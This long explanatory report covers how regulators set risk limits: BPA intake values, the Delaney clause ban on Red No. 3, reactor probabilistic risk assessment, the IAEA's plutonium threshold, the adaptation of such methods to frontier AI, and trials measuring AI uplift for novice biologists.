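Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make polycarbonate plastic and the epoxy linings of food cans, and small amounts of it pass into food. Industry makes about 10 million tons a year. Although researchers have studied BPA's toxicity for decades, the limits EFSA set in 2006 and 2023 differ by a factor of 250,000. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) compare that difference to much of the range between highly toxic and relatively harmless substances.

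The table shows how EFSA and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) calculated their limits. All doses are in micrograms (µg, thousandths of a milligram) per kg of body weight per day.

| Assessment | Effect in animals | Point of departure | Conversion to a human dose | Uncertainty factor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2006 | Lower body and organ weights in rodents | 5,000 | None | 100 | 50 |
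| EFSA, 2015 (temporary) | Changed kidney weight in mice | 8,960 | × 0.068 | 150 | 4 |
| EFSA, 2023 | More Th17 immune cells in mice | 0.53 | × 0.0155 | 50 | 0.0002 |
| BfR, 2023 | Lower sperm counts in rats | 26 and 50 | × 0.2 to 1.55 | Probability distributions | 0.2 |

EFSA's 2023 limit is 20,000 times lower than its 2015 limit. Most of the cut came from the choice of effect, which lowered the point of departure by a factor of nearly 17,000. The change in the conversion to a human dose accounts for only about a factor of four, and a smaller uncertainty factor partly offset the cut.

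#### The mouse study

The new effect was an increase in Th17 cells, a type of white blood cell involved in inflammation. Researchers gave pregnant mice BPA in their drinking water at 0.475, 4.75 or 47.5 µg per kg per day, and continued until the pups were three weeks old. They then measured what share of certain immune cells in the offspring's spleens were Th17 cells. Leist and colleagues report that among females, the share rose from about 1.2% in the control group to 2.1% at the middle dose and 3.2% at the highest.

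EFSA therefore had a control group, several doses and a response that grew with the dose. It chose a 40% increase in the cells as its benchmark because healthy people's levels vary considerably. It then calculated a lower bound of 0.53 µg for the dose that causes this increase. EFSA converted this to a human dose of 8.2 nanograms (ng, thousandths of a microgram) in its official opinion, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023).

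The usual factors of 2.5 and 10 applied, but the panel also worried that some other effect might occur at even lower doses. It used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists where data are missing. On average, the experts put the chance that the lowest benchmark dose for a relevant effect was below 8.2 ng at between 57% and 73%, and individual answers varied more widely. The panel added a factor of 2, which it judged large enough to make the chances about even:

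$$\frac{8.2\ \text{ng/kg}}{2.5 \times 10 \times 2} = 0.164\ \text{ng/kg, rounded to}\ 0.2\ \text{ng/kg}$$

EFSA considered applying a further factor for the step from extra immune cells to disease, but it did not do so because it lacked both the data and the guidance to choose a number.

#### Is a change in cells a harm?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs, agreed that the cells had increased in the mice but would not accept this as a basis for the limit. EFSA and EMA (2023) set out the disagreement in a joint report. Both agencies sometimes use an intermediate effect, an early change that may lead to disease. EMA wants direct evidence from the studies themselves that the change causes the disease, whereas EFSA will infer the link from the whole body of evidence, even if no single study follows the whole process.

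EFSA pointed out that Th17 cells play a part in inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis and some kinds of asthma, and that drugs acting on the same pathway work against chronic inflammation of the body's linings. The BfR replied that it was unclear whether the extra cells cause such diseases or just accompany them, and that drugs against Th17 cells had failed against several of them. The mice with extra Th17 cells were healthy.

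In a large American study, rats received BPA from the womb to two years of age, at doses of up to 25,000 µg per kg per day. According to the BfR, researchers looked for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found no harm. EFSA answered that the study had not measured Th17 cells. The study therefore doesn't disprove the mouse result, but it did look for the kind of harm that would make an increase in these cells a concern.

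The critics also doubted the dose. The mice lived in polycarbonate cages, which can release BPA, and ate standard feed that nobody had tested for BPA. To convert the mouse dose to a human one, EFSA used measurements from only one or two animals at a time over a single hour. The BfR thinks this choice alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low. Leist and colleagues also say that the raw data are unavailable and that no independent researchers have confirmed the result. EFSA, however, cites later mouse studies that found similar effects at similar doses.

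These objections make 0.2 ng hard to defend as a precise limit, but they don't show that the older limits were safe. Lambré and colleagues found effects on the ovaries, sperm and uric acid at benchmark doses at most seven times higher than the one for Th17 cells. If EFSA had ignored the immune cells and otherwise kept its method, its limit would still have been thousands of times lower than in 2015. EMA disputes some of those effects too, because a change in sperm movement or the number of egg follicles does not by itself show that a mouse is less fertile. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, a 2023 commentary, still argues that the weight of evidence clearly supports EFSA's cut.

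#### A thousandfold gap

The BfR set its limit at 0.2 µg per kg, a thousand times higher than EFSA's. The starting doses account for a factor of about 50 of the difference, and the conversion from rodents to people accounts for another factor of 13 to 100. Both agencies used the same human data for that conversion but combined them with different animal studies.

The two agencies also treated uncertainty differently: EFSA multiplied single numbers together, while the BfR used a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity. The BfR then chose a limit that it expects, with 95% confidence, to protect 99% of the population. Its limit has an explicit target, which a factor of 100 lacks, though the target still depends on the choice of studies and distributions.

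In June 2026 Britain's Committee on Toxicity sided with the BfR and adopted its limit, calling it highly, but not excessively, conservative. The *Supplementary statement to the COT’s position paper on bisphenol A (BPA)* (2026) accepts that BPA raises Th17 cells, but finds no adequate evidence that this consistently leads to disease in people. The committee decided that its own full assessment would take too long, so it reviewed the existing ones and searched for newer studies. Its agreement is therefore weaker corroboration than a second calculation would have been.

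The FDA reached a third position in 2024, according to Britain's Committee on Toxicity. The FDA reviewed four studies of BPA's effects on sperm. Germany's BfR had calculated its limit from the two that found harm. The FDA gave more weight to the two that found none, and kept its NOAEL of 5,000 µg per kg. Dividing that by 100 would give 50 µg per kg, which was EFSA's limit in 2006. The Committee on Toxicity considered the FDA's review clear and scientifically robust, but still preferred the BfR's conclusion.

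From the measured curves, the agencies could agree on what the mice had received in their water and how their cells had changed, and they could trace a thousandfold gap to particular choices. The curves did not give them a definition of harm, a rule for choosing between conflicting studies, or a standard of proof. EFSA and EMA met to resolve their differences and concluded that they could not, because they had different purposes, methods and definitions of an adverse effect.

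#### From a limit to a ban

How much the gap matters depends on how much people take in. EFSA's estimates, mostly from data collected between 2008 and 2012, put daily intake at 0.1 to 0.4 µg per kg for adults and 0.2 to 0.9 µg per kg for children. These intakes are 500 to 4,500 times EFSA's new limit. The top of each range also exceeds the German limit, at twice the limit for adults and 4.5 times for children. Tighter rules have probably reduced intake since then, and both the BfR and the British committee have asked for new measurements.

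The European Union previously allowed up to 0.05 mg of bisphenol A (BPA) to pass into each kilogram of food. A limit based on the new tolerable daily intake would be much lower, and no laboratory method can reliably measure BPA at that level. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024) gives this as one reason for prohibiting almost all use of BPA in materials that touch food. It also restricts other hazardous bisphenols, since manufacturers might otherwise replace BPA with a chemical that carries similar risks.

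Food Packaging Forum's *EU BPA ban reaches main transition deadline* reports that the main deadline passed on July 20, 2026. Manufacturers may no longer introduce most new BPA-based food packaging to the EU market, though some cans for fruit, vegetables and fish have until January 2028. The ban exempts the linings of very large tanks and certain filtration membranes, as long as no detectable BPA gets into the food.

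### Red No. 3: a limit that ignores dose

The experts on aspartame and BPA were trying to find an amount people could safely consume. American law does not let the FDA do this for additives that cause cancer. Under the Delaney clause, which Congress adopted for food additives in 1958 and extended to colours in 1960, the agency may not authorize an additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025) points out that the ban applies even if the cancer occurs only in animals and the probability of risk to people is low or zero.

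Red No. 3 is a synthetic dye that gives some sweets and medicines a cherry colour. In 2022 campaigners petitioned the FDA to apply the clause to it, citing two studies in which male rats developed cancer after high doses. The FDA (2025) agreed that the dye had caused the cancers, but said it did so through a hormonal mechanism that occurs in rats and not in humans. In January 2025 it withdrew the dye's authorization anyway, "as a matter of law". Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025) reports that food manufacturers have until January 15, 2027 to stop using the dye, that makers of ingested drugs have until January 18, 2028, and that other countries still allow some uses.

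The Delaney clause requires a ban once an additive is identified as a carcinogen. If the FDA concluded that aspartame causes cancer in rats, it would have to ban the sweetener too, regardless of JECFA's calculations about diet drinks. Congress passed the clause when scientists could not establish a safe dose for any carcinogen. Radiation regulators could not establish a safe dose either, but under the linear no-threshold model, risk falls with dose, so they can accept risks they judge small enough.

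A rule like this spares the regulator from arguing about extrapolation, uncertainty factors or how much people eat. But it can remove a product that the regulator does not consider dangerous, and someone still has to apply it. The FDA banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because it caused cancer in rats, but left it in food for another 35 years.

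## Reactors and weapons material: limits built from models of rare events

Reactor meltdowns are too rare to compare at several "doses", as toxicologists do with a sweetener, and researchers would not cause more of them for study. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a rare accident by combining the failure rates of the parts that would have to fail.

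Early regulators had no such method and relied on distance. In the late 1940s a US committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed that nobody should live within a certain number of miles of a reactor:

$$\text{distance in miles} = 0.01\sqrt{\text{power in kilowatts}}$$

The committee's formula required an empty zone of five miles around a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts. The formula contained no probability, and the committee defended its caution by pointing to how little anyone knew. The formula soon became unworkable because the zones around some reactors at Hanford, a plutonium production site in Washington State, extended beyond the site's borders. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran Hanford, proposed calculating the chance of a disaster from the chain of small malfunctions leading to it. Within eight months the company found that it could not get realistic answers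 this way. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) explains that the statisticians didn't know the reactors, the engineers didn't know the statistics, and nobody could think of every way a reactor might fail.

### Fault trees and event trees

The nuclear industry later borrowed a better tool from missile engineers, the fault tree, which starts with a failure and works backward to its possible causes. An event tree traces the possible outcomes of a mishap.

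Suppose an invented reactor loses its outside power supply once every ten years and then needs backup cooling. It has two backup pumps, either of which is enough, and both depend on a single valve. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the valve sticks four times in 10,000. Backup cooling therefore fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks. Engineers multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must happen together, and add the probabilities of alternatives (which is accurate enough when they are small):

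$$(0.01 \times 0.01) + 0.0004 = 0.0005$$

That is the fault tree, and the event tree covers what happens after the power fails. If backup cooling fails too, the operators have an 80% chance of restoring cooling in time. If they don't, the core melts, and the containment building around it has a 90% chance of keeping the radioactive material in.

| Outcome after a power loss | Calculation | Frequency |
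|---|---|---|
| Backup cooling works | 0.1 × 0.9995 | About once in 10 years |
| Backup fails, operators restore cooling | 0.1 × 0.0005 × 0.8 | Once in 25,000 years |
| Core melts, containment holds | 0.1 × 0.0005 × 0.2 × 0.9 | Once in about 110,000 years |
| Core melts, containment fails | 0.1 × 0.0005 × 0.2 × 0.1 | Once in a million years |

The last two rows add up to one core melt in 100,000 years. Analysts can calculate this rate without observing a melt because pumps and valves fail often enough for them to count the failures.

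But the calculation assumes that the two pumps fail independently. If the same crew fitted the same faulty part to both, one failure makes the other much more likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the extreme case, where the pumps always fail together, the chance of losing both is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000, and the core melts about once in 4,800 years, twenty times as often as if the pumps failed independently.

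### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the first full calculation of this kind. Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's technical advisers, was persuaded but uneasy, and asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" (American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

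When the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) came out, American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record alone could show, with 95% confidence, only that melts occurred less than about once in 67 reactor-years. The study's estimate of one in 20,000 reactor-years was about 300 times lower than that bound, and the difference came from its event and fault trees.

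The team also estimated that, with 100 plants running, an American's chance of dying in a reactor accident would be one in five billion a year, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. They estimated that their accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. They left it to society to judge what risk was acceptable, though such comparisons encouraged readers to conclude that reactors were safe enough.

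After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, with both critics and defenders of the study among its members. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's method but criticized its numbers. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a melt was too high or too low. They were certain that its error range was too narrow, but could not say by how much.

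Some of the flaws made the estimated risk too low, and others made it too high. Rasmussen's team had probably underestimated common-cause failures, and the reviewers doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team thought. But the team also didn't account for operators improvising in an emergency, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975.

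The reviewers especially disliked how the team had handled common causes. When the team had a high and a low estimate, it sometimes took their geometric mean. For the two invented pumps, with estimates of one in 100 and one in 10,000, this would give one in 1,000 without any new evidence about the pumps. For the failure of a reactor's emergency shutdown system, the two estimates differed by a factor of a million.

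In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. But the statement, which the agency's chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), supported wider use of the method. NRC staff could use it to compare designs or accident sequences, but could calculate the absolute probability of a subsystem's failure only with adequate data. This division was sensible because an error that affects two designs equally has little effect on a comparison between them.

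A contractor's report, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, concluded that the study's central estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error range was 13 times too narrow. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the Lewis panel, questioned whether anyone could use the method for what the industry most wanted, which was to show with high confidence that the chance of a melt was well below the limit set by experience.

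### What experience has added

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The 1975 study had correctly identified small leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error as important sources of risk, but Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this.

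Its overall estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years looked worse. American plants had accumulated a few hundred reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied roughly a 2% chance of a melt in that time. A single accident can't refute the estimate, but it makes a higher rate more plausible.

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had severe meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That rate, about one per 4,000 reactor-years, is only a rough check on the 1975 figure, because the Chernobyl reactor was very different from the American designs that Rasmussen's team analysed. The Fukushima meltdowns also weren't independent events, since the same tsunami knocked out the backup power for all three reactors.

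Data on components accumulate much faster. At the Kahl reactor in Germany, engineers found that every new relay in the emergency shutdown circuit had the same defect. The plastic coating had not cured properly and could stop the relay from opening. Having several relays gave no protection, because they would all have stuck. A similar fault turned up during tests at the Monticello plant in Minnesota. NRC staff used the Kahl failure to recalculate how often a reactor might fail to shut down when needed, and Lewis and colleagues took the result to mean that the risk was higher than the 1975 study had estimated.

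The Union of Concerned Scientists has made the same complaint about a backup shutdown system in General Electric's reactors, which it says has been much less reliable in practice than in risk assessments. It also compares Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, then revised that to only twice as likely. The group chose these examples to argue against the NRC's reliance on risk assessments, but a sixfold change in one plant's relative risk is a good reason not to treat such results as measurements.

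### Deciding how safe a reactor should be

After Three Mile Island, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety drafted numerical limits for discussion. The committee saw choosing them as mainly a social and political task, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

The NRC set its safety goals in 1986. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risks to society should be no greater than those of other practical ways to generate electricity. The agency then set numerical limits for these goals. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

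The Reactor Safety Study put an American's chance of dying in any accident at about one in 1,600 a year, so the first limit, 0.1% of that, is about one in 1.6 million a year. The NRC thought 0.1% was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but it also said that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The NRC chose the figure as a matter of policy and gave its reason, much as it did when it compared radiation workers with workers in other industries.

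A 1983 trial version of the goals also aimed to keep core melts below one in 10,000 reactor-years. The commissioners dropped that number in 1986, although their advisers wanted to keep it. Instead, they proposed that the staff examine a guideline of less than one large release of radioactive material per million reactor-years. The invented reactor is exactly at that figure if its pumps fail independently, and about 20 times above it if they always fail together. The NRC kept its ordinary rules alongside the goals. Those rules require conservative design and several layers of protection, which remain in place even if the calculation is wrong.

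Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours also depends on calculation when a design is new, because one aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

These calculations cover only accidental failures, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to consider deliberate acts. It inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, and it plans these inspections around a "significant quantity" of each material, which is 8 kg for plutonium.

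Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the agency's definition of the term as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". Inspectors must be able to notice when that much is missing, and they try to visit often enough that nobody could divert it between inspections. The quantity doesn't limit how much plutonium a country may own. The world had about 316 tons of separated civilian plutonium in 2020, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, or nearly 40,000 significant quantities.

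The 8 kg figure, which the IAEA still uses, dates from 1977, when an expert advisory group proposed values for the significant quantity, the time allowed for detecting a diversion, the probability of detecting it and the rate of false alarms. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how the group offered these values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections.

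Physics gives this limit a firmer foundation than most expert judgements have, because no explosion is possible below some amount of plutonium. But the amount a bomb-maker needs in practice depends on skill. The IAEA's figure is based on a first-generation weapon and includes an allowance for material lost in processing. In the 1990s, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that this figure was too high because a bomb-maker could manage with considerably less. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says advanced weapons programmes can use less than half as much. The US Department of Energy has the same physics available but uses 4 kg for its own purposes, and Moore attributes the difference to the department's assumptions about the adversary.

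Cost is another reason the figure has not been lowered. Moore calculates that cutting it to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. The IAEA is chronically short of funds, so its member states would have to agree to pay for the change. If the critics are right, however, someone could divert enough material for a weapon without taking a full significant quantity. The figure is easier to defend as a way of allocating inspectors than as a guarantee that smaller losses are harmless.

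The IAEA assumes that a government might cheat and plans inspections that would catch it in time, so it can use this number without estimating how likely cheating is.

### What carries over to AI

In February 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held a session at the AI Action Summit in Paris where people from the nuclear and aviation industries compared approaches to limits with AI developers, researchers and officials. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarizes the discussion under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants thought it would be hard to set precise probabilities for AI because the systems are new, keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents. Some objected that nuclear power had also been new when people began discussing limits for it.

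The objection is partly right. Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to count either, but it had records of pumps, valves and relays, or at least of similar equipment. AI developers have no obvious equivalent to those records.

The participants also had trouble translating between capability thresholds and risk thresholds. They warned against applying one standard to every danger, since cybercrime is well established while the risks from autonomous AI are newer. They acknowledged that every threshold involves a judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that a precise-looking probability can obscure that judgement. The session produced no common number, and its organizers listed how to measure each type of threshold as an open question.

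Probabilistic risk assessment needs known parts, failure rates for those parts, and a system that stays much the same between measurement and use. If someone sabotaged the invented reactor, its parts would still be known, and the fault tree would still show which combinations of failures would stop the cooling. But the failure rates would no longer apply. Two pumps that fail together by accident once in 10,000 attempts will fail together every time if someone disables both, and a saboteur can use the fault tree to choose which parts to disable. The system doesn't stay the same either, because an attacker can study each new defence and look for a way around it.

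For this reason Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its calculation, and Lewis and colleagues agreed that nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. The NRC had no basis for measuring the risk of sabotage, so it excluded sabotage from its 1983 safety goals and dealt with it through security requirements instead.

A threat model for AI misuse includes such an adversary from the start. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems lack the other requirements too. Engineers can combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like that. Developers keep retraining and replacing their models, and a capable model might discover ways to fail that its designers never considered. The paper compares the problem to assessing a control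 system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Wisakanto and colleagues propose keeping the structure of probabilistic risk assessment but giving up its precision. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level while holding the others constant, and ask what harm would become possible. They then trace the steps from the system to the harm and estimate its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of single values. A workbook records the evidence and assumptions and combines the results into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favour covering many risks roughly over analysing a few in depth.

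Broad bands avoid the false precision of a figure like one in five billion, and a written record of assumptions gives critics something specific to dispute. Yet an assessor who puts a biological attack in a band of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 a year still needs a rough estimate of how many people will try and how often they will succeed. Modellers can attempt such estimates for cyberattacks, which are common, but attacks that could kill thousands are too rare. Tests of the AI model help only partly because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, they show only the minimum it can do.

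Lewis and colleagues advised in 1978 that where data are inadequate, analysts can still use the trees to map how an accident might unfold, but should state the limits of their knowledge and feel no pressure to quantify beyond setting bounds. The AI proposal closely follows the first part of this advice, but its report card asks for a likelihood band for every risk assessed, which brings back some of the pressure to quantify.

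## Biological weapons: what the uplift trials have measured

Biological attacks are too rare for researchers to plot their frequency against the abilities of AI models, so they measure uplift at an earlier step. In the closest thing AI has to the solvent experiment, they give volunteers a biology task and let some of them use AI models.

The largest such laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

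### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Over the next eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The laboratory had everything they needed, but staff told them only what to achieve, not how. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

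Three of the trial's five tasks formed its core: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered completion of all three as their main outcome before the trial began.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
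| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks, but slightly fewer of its members completed the core.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished, so chance could have changed the result. Two more completions in the group with AI models would have put that group ahead. Its completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a large reduction, no effect or a doubling.

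A trial of this size could miss a real doubling in the success rate. Suppose that 4% of novices can complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 8% can with a model. The expected number of completions would be about three in the internet-only group and six in the model group. But in about 18% of such trials, the model group would, by chance, have no more completions than the internet-only group.

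Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people in each group, by the same kind of calculation as for the radiation studies. Active Site's groups were a quarter of that size. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of roughly 19% and 40%, and groups of 75 would have been large enough to detect that difference. At the rate they saw in the control group, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

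The researchers therefore combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in the tasks' difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. This analysis uses much more of the data than one based on the nine completions, but it is less trustworthy than a planned analysis because the researchers turned to it after seeing how few people had finished.

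Other results also suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI models successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

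### What people had expected

Most forecasters had expected a larger effect. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists.

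| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At a completion rate of 27%, about 21 novices in the group with AI models would have finished, but four did. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but it is less clear that they were wrong about uplift. Their median forecasts imply that models would slightly more than double the completion rate, and the trial can't exclude an effect of that size.

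After learning the result, the forecasters became much more cautious. Their median prediction was that 7% of the group with AI models would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that scores on AI benchmarks have tended to rise faster than most forecasters expected.

### Larger effects on a computer

Novices gain much more from AI when they can do the whole task on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and several universities, tested 57 novices on problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems and used either the internet alone or the internet with several AI models from mid-2025.

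In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants' accuracy rose with AI from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. The researchers describe participants with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

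The gain disappeared on one of the eight sets, a long virology exercise for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants without AI scored 58% and those with AI 53%. The comparison has other flaws, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But the result suggests that models help partly by finding the right source, and that uplift depends on what the control group already has.

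In a smaller laboratory trial, the group with AI also did better, but ten participants are too few to show much. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology lab. They had to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group and three in the internet group had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three and two of them respectively.

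Staff at Los Alamos helped anyone who got stuck, so the control group may have done better than it would have without help. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because most people could do it without AI. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, because hardly anyone could finish the core tasks with or without AI. Toxicologists likewise learn little about the shape of a dose-response curve from doses that make all of the rats ill or none of them.

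### Why test scores did not carry over to the bench

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial who works at the AI evaluation group METR. The participants in Cambridge had access to o3, and the possible explanations for why it didn't help them more have different implications for later models.

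One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in Cambridge rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show hand movements. In a preliminary version of the Los Alamos trial, a model with vision and voice features repeatedly instructed volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

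But lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. Researchers had expected people without a teacher to struggle to grow cells, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in their SecureBio essay *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that most basic laboratory skills take only weeks or months to learn.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the Active Site participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that many people failed at DNA assembly because of choices they made on a computer before the hands-on work began. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group who requested the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only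 29 people in that group used an approach that could have worked, and that the models had often given wrong advice.

Of those 29 people, 12 (41%) succeeded. The people who chose a workable approach may also have been better at the bench, so the rate among all novices given good advice could be lower. Still, the 41% rate suggests that a lack of manual skill explains less of Active Site's result than it first appeared to. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. If bad advice was the main obstacle, newer models could give novices considerably more uplift, whereas a lack of manual skill would take longer to overcome.

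Novices may also get less help from a model than it could give. Specialists usually write the questions in biology benchmarks, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. In Cambridge, 40% of the group with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. In the computer-based study, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. People might get better at using the models with practice, even if the models stayed the same.

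The benchmarks may also use unrealistically clear data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, points out that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. OpenAI therefore built a test from 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw data. This may predict laboratory performance better, but it tests AI agents working alone rather than people working with them.

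### Trained biologists, but only on paper

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that people with some university training in biology could benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site's participants had little experience, so their results don't show whether this is true.

Developers have tested people with more training. Anthropic included two uplift trials in its 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. In one, PhD-level biologists used models to help write a virology protocol. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the report's chapter on dangerous capabilities, reports that people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the still older Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In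 the other trial, which concerned a catastrophic scenario, no plan was judged both to have gained a lot from the model and to be likely to succeed.

These biologists worked on paper, so their trials can't show whether the improvement would carry over to laboratory work. Someone with years of practice could carry out a good protocol more reliably than Active Site's undergraduates, so giving them a better protocol is more worrying. But nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI uplift with trained biologists. Righetti expects such trials to be much harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight.

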